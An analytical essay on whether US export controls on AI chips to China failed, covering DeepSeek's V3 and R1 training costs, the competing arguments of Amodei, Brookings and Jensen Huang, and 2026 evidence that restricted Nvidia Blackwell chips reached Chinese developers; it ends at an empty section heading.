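# DeepSeek and US chip export controls: whether the controls failed, and what bargaining power they give

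## The chip controls, DeepSeek's models and what failure could mean

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to sell China the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips and much of the equipment that makes them, and it usually refuses to grant one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these export controls. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of a hedge fund, released a reasoning model called R1 that came close to the best American one. A few weeks earlier it had said that training the model on which R1 was built cost less than $6 million. Many people concluded that the controls had failed, while others concluded that they had barely begun to work. Much of the disagreement is about which chips the rules covered and when, and what anyone could reasonably expect a limit on chips to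 achieve.

### Why chips, and what the rules restricted

Developers train an AI model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, over trillions of words of text, which takes an enormous amount of computing power, or compute. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the compute used to train notable models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. The largest system it identified in March 2025 was Colossus, which belonged to Elon Musk's company xAI and held 200,000 chips that cost about $7 billion. A government can control these chips more easily than algorithms, which can be emailed abroad, because chips can be counted and stopped at a border and only a handful of companies can design or make them.

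The official reasons for the controls were military. In its October 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) listed nuclear and hypersonic weapons design, battlefield decision-making and mass surveillance among the Chinese uses it wanted to hinder. It also argued that China's policy of fusing civilian and military industry had weakened older controls, which depended on exporters knowing how the buyer would use the goods. The new chip rule therefore applied to the whole country.

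That rule covered a chip only if it reached two thresholds. The first was a processing score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the trillions of operations the chip can perform each second by the number of bits in each operation. A chip performing 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second would reach it, as would one performing 600 trillion 8-bit operations. The second was a data transfer rate of 600 gigabytes a second to and from other chips. Developers split a large model across thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so a slow link makes a fast chip less useful for training. Exporters needed a licence for any chip that reached both thresholds, and BIS reviewed most applications with a presumption of denial.

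Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers use, had to stay under only one of the 2022 rule's two limits. Its leading chip at the time, the H100, scored about 16,000 and had a link speed of 900 gigabytes a second. For China it made the H800, which matched the H100's speed at AI arithmetic but had a slower link. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), DeepSeek's account of its hardware, gives the H800's link speed as 400 gigabytes a second. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives 300. DeepSeek's figure is probably more reliable because it ran the chips, but either speed was legal under the rule. According to IFP, another think tank, Nvidia could sell the H800 in China for nearly seven months before Washington blocked it.

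BIS blocked the H800 with its October 2023 rule. It had decided that chips of this kind could "provide nearly comparable AI model training capability", as quoted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, so it dropped the link-speed test. Any data-centre chip scoring 4,800 or more now needed a licence. So did a chip scoring at least 1,600 if its performance density, meaning its score divided by the area of its silicon in square millimetres, reached 5.92. The density test was meant to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips instead. Officials told reporters that this test would capture the H800, according to Export Compliance Daily, but the chip's score of 16,000 already put it well above the 4,800 threshold. BIS also extended the licence requirement to more than 40 further countries, and to companies headquartered in China wherever they bought the chips.

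Nvidia responded with the H20, which performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second. That gives it a score of 2,368 and, on a chip of 814 square millimetres, a density of about 2.9. Both figures are below the 2023 rule's lower band, in which exporters had to notify BIS and wait for an answer. That band began at a score of 2,400, or at a density of 3.2 for chips scoring at least 1,600. Because the rules no longer limited the speed of the link between chips, Nvidia restored it to 900 gigabytes a second. It also gave the H20 more memory than the H100 has. The H20 is poor at raw calculation but good at moving data, so it is better suited to answering users' questions than to training.

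| Chip | Calculation score | Link (gigabytes a second) | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | about 16,000 | 900 | licence needed | licence needed |
| H800 | about 16,000 | 400 | no licence | licence needed |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | no licence | no licence until April 2025 |

When Washington required licences for the H20, Nvidia took a multibillion-dollar charge on its inventory (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, 2026). The policy has since loosened in places. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200 (Congressional Research Service, *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips*, 2026).

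By December 2024 BIS was also targeting China's ability to make such chips itself. The law firm Dorsey (2024) counted new controls on 24 categories of chipmaking equipment and three kinds of software, plus 140 companies added to the Entity List, the register of firms that American suppliers need a licence to serve. The same package restricted high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside an AI processor and feeds it data. Without this memory, a country that can make good processors still can't build a competitive AI chip.

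None of these rules provides a way to track a chip after its sale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls depend on checking who is using a chip and detecting its diversion through third countries, but provide no means of doing either. CSET noted after the 2023 rule that Chinese companies could also still use restricted chips remotely by renting them from cloud providers, including American ones.

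### What DeepSeek built, and with what

DeepSeek released V3, a general language model, in December 2024. According to its own *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) using 2,048 H800 chips, and the main stage of training took less than two months. On standard tests, V3 roughly matched GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were then among the leading American models without special training in reasoning.

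The famous cost figure comes from a table in that report. The main training stage took 2.664 million chip-hours, extending the model to longer texts took 119,000, and the finishing stages took 5,000, for a total of 2.788 million. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that comes to $5.576 million. The figure therefore covers only renting the chips for the final training run, which produced the released model. DeepSeek stated next to the figure that it left out earlier research and trial experiments. It also leaves out salaries and the price of buying the cluster. It can fairly be compared with the cost of another company's final run, but not with that company's annual budget.

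DeepSeek's reported chip-hours, which some people doubted, are believable on a rough check. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per token for each parameter in use. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the run took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Over 2.664 million chip-hours, that is around 340 trillion operations a second per chip. This is a plausible rate, about a third of an H800's theoretical maximum with 16-bit numbers. The check can't show how many other chips DeepSeek had or how many failed attempts came before this run.

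*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) compares V3 with Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model of similar or lower quality. Llama took 30.84 million hours on H100s to train, about eleven times as many GPU hours as V3. Most of the difference is probably because Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters on every token, which is also about eleven times the 37 billion that V3 uses.

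V3 uses only 37 billion parameters for each token because it is a "mixture of experts". Most of its 671 billion parameters are divided among many small sub-networks, and each token goes to only a few of them. The idea is years older than DeepSeek, so American developers could use it too. Another technique, multi-head latent attention, makes the model cheaper to run by compressing what it keeps in memory about the text so far. DeepSeek also did most of the multiplication in 8-bit rather than 16-bit numbers, which in theory doubles the speed, and found in trial runs that this changed the training error by less than 0.25%. A scheduling method called DualPipe let the chips calculate and exchange data at the same time; without this overlap, communication would have taken about as long as calculation. The engineers also sent each token to at most four servers to limit the traffic between them.

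Part of this was a direct response to the export rules. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* explains that the team avoided tensor parallelism, a common way of splitting each layer of a model across several chips, during training because the H800's slower link between chips made it inefficient. The 2022 rule therefore made DeepSeek spend more engineering time. Nobody outside the company can say how much compute it also lost.

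R1 followed in January 2025. DeepSeek made it by giving V3's base model further training in working through problems step by step, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) sets out the method. In a first version, R1-Zero, the model wrote 16 answers to each question and a program checked them. Each answer's reward then depended on how it compared with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

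Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn 1, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. Training then pushes the model toward whatever the right answers had in common. Comparing each answer with the rest of its group uses fewer resources than the older standard method. During this training, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its output mixed Chinese and English and was hard to read, and R1 needed several further stages, including training on worked examples, to fix this.

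R1's nearest rival was o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, released in full the month before. DeepSeek reported that R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME mathematics exam, against 79.2% for o1, and nearly matched it on competitive programming. R1 was behind on graduate-level science questions (71.5% to 75.7%) and well behind on short factual questions (30.1% to 47.0%). DeepSeek took o1's scores mostly from OpenAI's publications because o1 was hard to access from mainland China. R1 could fairly be called close to the frontier in mathematics and code, but that description is a bit generous for general knowledge.

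The extra training took 147,000 H800 hours, or $294,000 at the same assumed rent, bringing the disclosed total for V3 and R1 to about $5.9 million. That total excludes preparatory experiments that DeepSeek ran with a smaller model on A100s, an older Nvidia chip.

DeepSeek let anyone download and use R1 for free. On Monday 27 January 2025, a week after the release, Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%, erasing nearly $600 billion of its market value, then the largest one-day loss for any company. Investors feared that if good models needed so few chips, Nvidia would sell fewer of them. The fall reflected their expectations about demand and is very weak evidence about whether the controls were keeping chips out of China, although people soon treated the two questions as one. Some American policymakers spoke of a "Sputnik moment", and within months Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had argued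 that the controls mattered more than ever, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang had called them a failure.

### Three tests of failure

People who say that the controls failed may mean any of three things:

1. Capability: China can build models near the frontier, months rather than years behind the best American ones.
2. Compute: China can get enough chips to close the compute gap, the difference between the total AI computing power available to American and to Chinese developers.
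3. Leverage: the controls cost China so little that it would give nothing for their removal.

The controls fail a test if its statement is true.

R1 is strong evidence on capability, which is a fair standard for judging the policy because BIS said in 2023 that it was worried about chips that can "train frontier AI models". R1 is much weaker evidence on compute. The 2,048 chips used to train V3 are about a hundredth of the number in Colossus, so a country could be very short of chips and still find that many. Pilz and colleagues estimate that about 75% of AI supercomputer performance in early 2025 was in the United States and 15% in China. Their data cover only 10–20% of the world's capacity and classify machines by location rather than by who rents them, so the five-to-one ratio is rough.

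The best-known early evidence of leverage is a remark by DeepSeek's chief executive, which Sanderson and colleagues quote, that money had never been the company's difficulty and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". The remark suggests that the controls hurt DeepSeek, but it doesn't show that the Chinese government would make concessions to get chips.

An invented example shows how export controls can fail one test and pass others. Country A has a million AI chips and country B, under A's export controls, has 200,000. B uses 2,048 of them, about 1% of its stock, and two months later has a model nearly as good as A's best. The controls have failed on capability. Now suppose the models become popular, and each country needs 300,000 chips to serve its own users. A can do that and still have 700,000 left for research and for training the next model. B can't serve everyone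 even if it stops all research, so it rations access and falls behind on experiments. The controls have passed on compute, because the gap is as wide as before. They have also passed on leverage, because B's government might well make concessions to get another 300,000 chips.

A wide gap does not guarantee leverage, though. Even with the gap at five to one, B's government might turn down the offer because it thinks a flood of imported chips would ruin its own chipmakers while they are still learning. It might accept a few years of short supply so that it never has to depend on A again.

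## The arguments over DeepSeek

On 29 January 2025, two days after Nvidia's shares fell, Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued that DeepSeek's models made the export controls more important. The same day, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published an article arguing that the models were a sign the controls might be speeding up China's progress. In May, Jensen Huang of Nvidia called the controls a failure for a different reason, involving Nvidia's Chinese competitors. Nvidia earns money from chip sales that the controls restrict, and Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers who would use those chips.

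### How surprising the low cost was

Amodei's case in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* begins with scaling laws, the observation that models improve fairly smoothly as developers use more compute to train them. In his illustration, a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. Researchers also keep finding ways to get the same result from less compute. A discovery that doubles efficiency would cut the cost of the 40% model from $10 million to $5 million. In 2020 his team estimated that better algorithms alone cut costs by a factor of about 1.68 a year, and his guess for 2025 was about four.

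He then asked what a model like V3 ought to have cost if nothing unusual had happened. He compared it mainly with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had trained 9 to 12 months earlier for a few tens of millions of dollars. The calculation has two steps:

1. Time: if costs fall fourfold a year, they fall by a factor of 4^(9/12), or about 2.8, in nine months and by a factor of 4 in twelve. A model as good as Sonnet should therefore have been roughly three to four times cheaper by the time DeepSeek trained V3.
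2. Quality: Amodei judged V3 to be about two times worse on the scaling curve, meaning that a developer could match it with half the compute that a model as good as Sonnet would need.

Four times two is eight, so V3 could have cost an eighth as much as Sonnet and still been on trend. Amodei did not give Sonnet's exact cost. If it was $30 million, DeepSeek's disclosed $5.6 million was about a fifth of that, and if it was $40 million, about a seventh. Either ratio would fit his conclusion that DeepSeek was "on-trend at best". He wrote that it was new for a Chinese company to be the first to achieve the expected cost reduction.

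The result depends heavily on the fourfold annual rate, which is a guess. At the older rate of 1.68, the expected reduction is only about threefold, and V3's was larger. The result also depends on which American model is used for comparison. V3 took about an eleventh of the chip-hours of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which had come out only five months earlier and was no better. A fourfold annual rate predicts less than a twofold reduction over five months. But Llama's design used a lot of computing for its quality, so Meta may have been behind the trend rather than DeepSeek ahead of it. Amodei is probably right that V3 did not overturn the economics of AI, but his finding that it was "on trend" is less precise than his arithmetic suggests.

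Amodei was less impressed by R1. The kind of reinforcement learning that turned V3 into a reasoning model was new, and companies were still spending little on it. Raising that spending from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains, so any company with a strong base model could afford to catch up. Amodei expected this to end once the leading companies were spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on this training. On this view, R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 partly because DeepSeek's timing was lucky.

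Even if training gets cheaper for everyone, the side with more chips keeps its advantage. In Amodei's illustration, a tenfold gain in efficiency would raise the $10 million model from 40% to 60% and the $100 million model from 60% to 80%, leaving the richer developer still 20 points ahead. He expected companies to put every saving into smarter models instead of buying fewer chips, so he thought it made "no sense at all" to lift the controls on the grounds that the technology had become more efficient. *What DeepSeek r1 Means—and What It Doesn’t* (Ball, 2025) and *DeepSeek's Lesson* (RAND, 2025) also rejected the idea that DeepSeek had discredited the controls, although both criticized American policy.

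The same illustration contains the best objection to Amodei's argument. After the tenfold gain, the 60% model costs $10 million instead of $100 million. If Washington mainly worries about one ability, such as help with designing a weapon, cheaper training brings that ability within reach of a country with few chips, even if the United States remains far ahead. His argument therefore holds if the goal is to preserve the US lead, but not if it is to keep China below a fixed level of ability.

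### Tens of thousands of chips and millions of chips

Amodei's other argument was that DeepSeek had a large stock of chips. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, had reported that DeepSeek owned about 50,000 Hopper chips, roughly 24 times as many as it used to train V3. Amodei said that nobody could be certain of this. He estimated that the chips cost about $1 billion, or $20,000 each, and guessed that the big American AI companies had only two or three times as many. If so, it should not have been surprising that DeepSeek could build a strong model.

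He expected that building AI smarter than nearly all humans at nearly everything would take millions of chips, and that this would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027. At $20,000 each, a million chips cost $20 billion. He argued that a billion dollars' worth of trade can be hidden, but that ten billion is hard to hide and a hundred billion harder still. He added that a million chips might also be physically difficult to smuggle. He did not believe the controls were designed to stop China from getting a few tens of thousands of chips.

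Amodei is therefore applying the compute test. He more or less concedes the capability test, since he described V3 as close to American models that were 7 to 10 months older. He wanted to prevent China from getting millions of chips because he thought a temporary American lead might become lasting if AI systems began helping to build their successors.

His argument from scale seems right for a single buyer but is less convincing for a whole country. Twenty smuggling networks moving 50,000 chips each would supply a million, and none would have to be bigger than the operation he thought possible. The total would be easier to notice, but only if someone were checking for it, for instance in Nvidia's sales to countries with few data centres of their own.

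Chinese companies can also use chips remotely, without bringing them into China. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) listed this remote access and a "robust black market" as weaknesses that the controls had before DeepSeek became famous. Amodei discussed remote access soon after his essay, in an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology. He said it worried him less than China owning the chips, because the United States can cut off remote access instantly, while a country that owns chips can keep making models. He granted that customers keep any models they have already trained, and he wanted remote access stopped, at least on a large scale.

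Amodei also saw the mix of chips that DeepSeek reportedly had as a sign that the controls were "actually working and adapting". If the loopholes had been left open, he argued, DeepSeek would probably have had only H100s. About 10,000 of its chips were H100s, which the United States had never allowed Nvidia to sell to China, so he thought that smugglers or a shell company abroad must have supplied them. Others were H800s, probably shipped before they were banned in October 2023. The rest were H20s, which were still legal and which he wanted to ban.

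This is the weakest step in the essay. The H800 was nearly as good as the H100 for training and was legal at first, so a sensible company would have bought it even if smuggling had been easy. The mixture suggests that the rules affected which chips DeepSeek bought, but it is weak evidence that they limited how many. The figures were also unconfirmed. Nvidia said that DeepSeek's work fully complied with the export controls, and Brookings called the suggestion that DeepSeek had more computing power than it disclosed "as yet unsubstantiated".

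### Whether scarcity made DeepSeek efficient

Brookings argued that the controls had helped cause DeepSeek's success because "scarcity fosters innovation." American companies could buy as many chips as they could afford, so they had little reason to use them carefully. Chinese engineers could not simply fill more buildings with the best chips, so they looked for ways to train good models with fewer. One day China will make its own advanced chips, and it will then have plenty of compute as well as the efficient methods it learned during the shortage. Brookings concluded that the United States should try to stay ahead through investment and light regulation instead of trying to hold China back. The argument was conditional on DeepSeek's cost figures being accurate, and they appear plausible on a rough check.

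Brookings is applying the capability test. Its argument that scarcity pushed Chinese companies to economise depends on the controls having restricted their compute. That is in tension with its complaints about the black market and remote access, because the more easily Chinese companies can get around the controls, the less pressure they face to economise.

Amodei denied that the controls drove DeepSeek's innovations. He wrote that DeepSeek was not much more short of resources than the American companies were, that the controls "were not the main factor", and that its engineers were very talented. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said that chip bans, not money, were the company's problem, which counts against Amodei's claim that DeepSeek was hardly more constrained than its American rivals. Liang's remark also gives little support to Brookings, because he was describing the bans as an obstacle.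 But a company can be worse off for a shortage and still learn something from it, so his remark can't settle how much DeepSeek learned.

DeepSeek's technical papers help show which of its techniques were workarounds for the export controls. Its methods for dealing with the H800's slow chip-to-chip link recovered some of the performance that the export rules had taken away, and an American company with H100s would have had less need of them. The mixture-of-experts design, compressed memory and 8-bit arithmetic save compute or memory on any modern chip. Even a company with plenty of chips has good reason to want them, since it can use the savings to train a larger model.

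American companies were also becoming more efficient, even though no law limited their access to chips. Amodei noted that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 15 months after the original GPT-4, beat it on almost every benchmark at about a tenth of the price to users. Price is an imperfect guide to training cost, but such a steep fall is hard to explain if having plenty of chips makes engineers careless.

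DeepSeek's efficiency may also stem from its origins in High-Flyer, a hedge fund that used machine learning to trade. Gregory Allen, who studies AI policy at CSIS, told the House of Representatives' science committee that such funds intensively research unorthodox data-centre engineering to gain speed, and that DeepSeek's methods show the influence of that work. He saw some merit in the claim that DeepSeek's efficiency showed the controls were failing to restrain China's AI industry, but rejected the claim that DeepSeek had proved large numbers of advanced chips unnecessary.

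Every Chinese developer faced the same rules, so if scarcity were enough to produce a DeepSeek, there should have been several. In early 2025, Amodei counted three to five companies in the United States and one in China that could build models at or near the frontier, though Brookings was sure that others were working along similar lines. A shortage of chips also makes efficient methods harder to discover, since researchers need chips to test their ideas. The controls probably pushed DeepSeek further in a direction it was already taking. There is little evidence that they gave China a net advantage, particularly as DeepSeek published its methods and American companies with far more chips could copy them.

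### Huang's case for failure

On 21 May 2025, Jensen Huang told reporters at the Computex trade show in Taipei that "all in all, the export control was a failure". His main evidence was that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from 95% when Joe Biden took office to 50% (Dyos, 2025, *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips*). This argument did not depend on how DeepSeek had trained its models.

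Huang said that the controls had given talented Chinese companies "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to develop faster. Vaid (2025), in *US export curbs on AI chips to China 'a failure'*, quotes him as saying that buyers who could not get Nvidia's chips would take the second-best option. Increasingly, that meant chips from Huawei, the Chinese technology company. Sales that Nvidia lost to Huawei could then help pay for Huawei's next chip. Huang also wanted Chinese AI developers, who he said made up half of the world's AI researchers, to keep building with American technology. Axios reported that Sriram Krishnan, the White House's AI adviser, responded that the administration heard Nvidia's concerns but did not plan to loosen the restrictions on China.

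The fall in Nvidia's market share does not measure any of the three kinds of failure, because it compares Nvidia's sales with those of its rivals and leaves out how much compute China has in total. Suppose China buys 100,000 AI chips a year, 95,000 of them from Nvidia. If the controls cut Nvidia's sales to 30,000 and Chinese companies sell another 30,000, Nvidia's share falls to 50% and China gets 40% fewer chips than before. If Nvidia still sells 95,000 and Chinese companies also sell 95,000, Nvidia's share is again 50%, but China gets almost twice as many chips as before. Counting chips also treats weak and powerful ones as equal.

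Huang's prediction about Huawei is more relevant than his market-share figure, because if the controls help Chinese chipmakers develop faster, they may narrow the compute gap later even though they widen it now. They would also weaken American leverage, since China would have less reason to bargain for foreign chips if it had good ones of its own. It is hard to know how much of this growth the controls caused. China had subsidised its chipmakers for years before 2022, so some of the government support would have come anyway.

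Amodei had already answered this argument when ChinaTalk put it to him. He thought that Nvidia was probably right over 10 to 15 years, and that China would catch up. But he expected the critical period to come in 2026 or 2027, or by 2030 at the latest, which made such a long forecast "almost irrelevant". He also thought that American limits on chipmaking equipment would keep Huawei's chips well behind until then. The two men disagree more about timing than about Huawei. Someone who expects AI to transform the balance of power within a few years has reason to accept a stronger Huawei in the 2030s, but giving Huawei a protected market is a reason to worry if the contest is slower and the world's choice of hardware and software matters for decades.

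Huang's solution also needs Beijing's cooperation. If the Chinese government discourages companies from buying Nvidia's chips, Huawei has a protected market whatever Washington allows. In a sign of this, Nvidia disclosed that Chinese restrictions had prevented it from selling all the H200s for which it had American licences, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026).

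Huang's description of the Chinese market became gloomier during 2026. He said that Nvidia had "largely conceded" China to Huawei, though he still thought demand there was "quite large", according to eWeek's *Jensen Huang*. In a separate interview, covered in Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has 'all the chips they need'*, he said that China did not need American chips and that Huawei was "flourishing in our absence". The claim that China has all the chips it needs is about compute, unlike the Computex figure. If true, it would mean that the controls had failed on compute and probably on leverage too. He offered it as a judgement and gave no chip count to support it.

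### What Huang told Congress

In the first week of December 2026, Huang testified to both houses of Congress, which were investigating whether chips had reached China through Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia that denies wrongdoing. In his written remarks to two House committees on 1 December, he again argued that banning all chip sales to China would push it to build up its own industry, and he compared this with America's loss of ground in 5G mobile networks. He wrote that national security had to set boundaries, but that within them "America is stronger when U.S. companies compete". ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) described him as "doubling down". Nvidia had been less consistent. During the 11 days in November between Huang's resignation and his reinstatement, it announced that it had stopped shipping the H200 to China.

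Huang did change his position on smuggling. In 2025 he had said that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), a hostile press release from the committee's Republicans, says that in the closed-door interview he no longer denied it and called it a "complex problem". His public testimony two days later supports this account. Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, report that he told the Senate Banking Committee he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China. He said this happened after Nvidia had sold its chips to computer makers, and maintained that the company had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them.

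Huang was more conciliatory in his prepared text for the Senate, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), than in his remarks in Taipei. He neither repeated the word "failure" nor withdrew it. He wrote that America should always get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country, and that no company could stop smuggling alone. He and Amodei are closer than their public quarrel suggests, since both now say that the United States should have more compute than China. They still disagree about which chips to sell to China. Under questioning, Huang defended selling older generations where the government permits it, while Amodei had said in July that the United States should sell China no powerful chips at all.

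Huang's admission about smuggling also makes it harder to accept his claim that China has all the chips it needs. People rarely smuggle what they can easily buy at home. They might smuggle Nvidia's newest chips because those are better than Huawei's, even if Huawei's are plentiful, but then China would still be short of the chips that the controls are mainly meant to keep from it.

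## What later evidence shows about China's access to chips

On 12 November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, published evidence that four Chinese developers were using Blackwell, Nvidia's generation of chips after Hopper. This was three weeks before Huang told the Senate that people were smuggling Nvidia's chips into China. Blackwell chips need a US licence for export to China, and nobody has reported Washington granting one. DePue's study, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, looked for traces of the chips in models that the companies had released for anyone to download, without relying on leaks or insiders. Developers often don't disclose their hardware. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found no public sign of the training chips for more than 40% of models.

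### Identifying a chip from a model's starting numbers

A developer begins by filling a new model with random numbers, which training then adjusts. A program calculates these numbers from a single starting number, the seed, so the same seed on the same kind of chip gives the same values. The chip splits the work among many threads that run at once, and the number of threads depends on how many processor cores the chip has. Nvidia calls these cores streaming multiprocessors. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes each one as a group of smaller computing units.

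Suppose that each thread produces its own stream of random numbers and that the threads take turns setting the model's starting values. The fourth value is the first thread's second number if there are three threads, but the fourth thread's first number if there are four. The same seed therefore gives different starting values depending on the number of threads, so someone who recovers those values can work out the number of threads and, from that, the number of cores.

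Training changes the original values but can leave faint traces of them. DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout for the ones that best matched each released model. Faint traces can be detected because a model contains billions of numbers. The correlation between two unrelated lists of N numbers typically differs from zero by about 1/√N, which is 0.00001 for 10 billion numbers. A correlation of 0.001 would then be 100 times the usual chance variation, or 100 sigma. In a search of this size, the best match by chance alone should be about 8 sigma. The strongest matches for the six models that DePue linked to Blackwell ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma.

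| Developer | Last model matching Hopper | Models matching Blackwell | Cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3 (December 2024) | V4-Flash (April 2026) | 148 |
| | | V4-Pro (April 2026) | 152 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Kimi K3 (July 2026), K3.1-Pro (November 2026) | 152 |
| MiniMax | M2.7 (April 2026) | M3 (June 2026) | 148 |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash (August 2026) | Ling-3.1-flash (October 2026) | 152 |

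Nvidia's B200 and B300 have 148 cores, while the GB200 and GB300 have 152. DePue tested the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it was right every time. He also reproduced the matches for V4-Flash and Kimi K3 on real Blackwell chips. The newest models he could analyze from Alibaba, Tencent and three other Chinese developers still matched Hopper. The evidence may cover five models rather than six, because K3.1-Pro has the same seed as K3 and could be the same model with extra training.

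The method identifies the chip that created a model's starting values, and DePue infers that the same kind of chip did the training. This is likely, since a developer would have little reason to start a large model on Blackwell and then move it to a slower chip. Specially configured AMD chips could leave the same traces, but DePue ruled them out for V4-Flash and thought them very unlikely for the other models, and they also need a licence for export to China. He can't tell where the chips were, how the companies got access to them or whether anyone broke the law. Bought and rented chips would leave the same traces, and the US government said in July 2026 that Moonshot had both bought Blackwell systems and rented time on foreign clouds (Ferreira, 2026, *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*).

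DePue estimated that training V4-Pro took 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell chips for two to three months, though anything from 750 to 6,000 chips is possible. He used the same rule of thumb that makes DeepSeek's reported chip-hours for V3 believable, and assumed that the chips ran at 35% of their maximum speed. His method gives the same range for V3, for which DeepSeek had disclosed using 2,048 chips. By this estimate, V4-Pro needed about as many chips as V3, but each was more than twice as powerful.

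DeepSeek seems to have used the best American chips for V4, its next big model after its success in January 2025, once it had access to them. Many people had concluded from that success that Chinese developers could manage without those chips. V4 is still evidence that China can build strong models despite the controls, but not that it can do so without the chips they cover. A few thousand chips are also little evidence about the compute gap.

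### How many restricted chips reached China

SemiAnalysis, whose estimate of DeepSeek's chip stock Amodei had relied on, published a much larger figure for China as a whole on 4 December 2026. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) says that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity had ended up in China. It also estimates that the suspect trade visible in public customs records was worth at least about $11 billion in 2026 alone.

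Chinese customs data show 75 times as much in server imports from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwanese data show in server exports to China. Taiwan records the country it ships goods to, while China records the country where they were made, so a Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia counts as a Taiwanese export to Malaysia and a Chinese import from Taiwan. The mismatch suggests that many Taiwanese servers reach China through other countries, which can be legal.

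The weak point is that the customs category includes ordinary servers, which need no licence. Nanos and colleagues try to separate AI servers from ordinary ones by price. In the Malaysian and Indonesian trade, the average value per unit is $350,000 to $450,000, far too much for an ordinary server. Some of the AI servers could also be legal. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that about 40,000 licensed H200s have entered mainland China since December 2025. In eight-chip servers at $400,000 each, they would be worth $2 billion, so they can't explain most of the $11 billion.

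Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found a similar pattern on a smaller scale. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. SemiAnalysis's figure of 1.5 gigawatts is harder to check because the firm sells much of the underlying data to subscribers. The firm also has a commercial interest in finding things that public sources miss.

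Both figures can be roughly converted into numbers of chips. A Malaysian project for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, implies a price of about $70,000 per Blackwell chip. In a smuggling case involving the server maker Supermicro, $2.5 billion bought about 80,000 chips, or $31,000 each. Grunewald estimates that the servers holding those chips would need over 100 megawatts, or at least 1.25 kilowatts per chip. With cooling included, 2 kilowatts per chip is a reasonable upper estimate.

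| Estimate | Assumption | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| $11 billion in 2026 | $70,000 per chip | about 160,000 |
| $11 billion in 2026 | $31,000 per chip | about 350,000 |
| 1.5 gigawatts in total | 2 kilowatts per chip | 750,000 |
| 1.5 gigawatts in total | 1.25 kilowatts per chip | 1.2 million |

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives a lower total. It combines two estimates. The first adds up alleged cases of diverted or missing chips and adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The second is based on the number of sellers in China and how much each one traded. The combined estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, meaning chips with the computing power of that many H100s, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Many of the chips were more powerful than an H100, so the central estimate is only about 470,000 physical chips. Adding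 the suspect trade of 2026 raises that to between 630,000 and 820,000. SemiAnalysis's total is therefore plausible but may be somewhat high.

Amodei had argued that a billion dollars' worth of smuggling could be hidden, but that $10 billion or a million chips would be much harder to hide. If SemiAnalysis is right, smuggling passed $10 billion in 2026 and may be near a million chips. Amodei was right that trade on this scale is hard to hide, since outsiders found signs of it in public statistics. But they found them after the chips had arrived, too late to stop the shipments.

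### Remote access and the November 2026 rule

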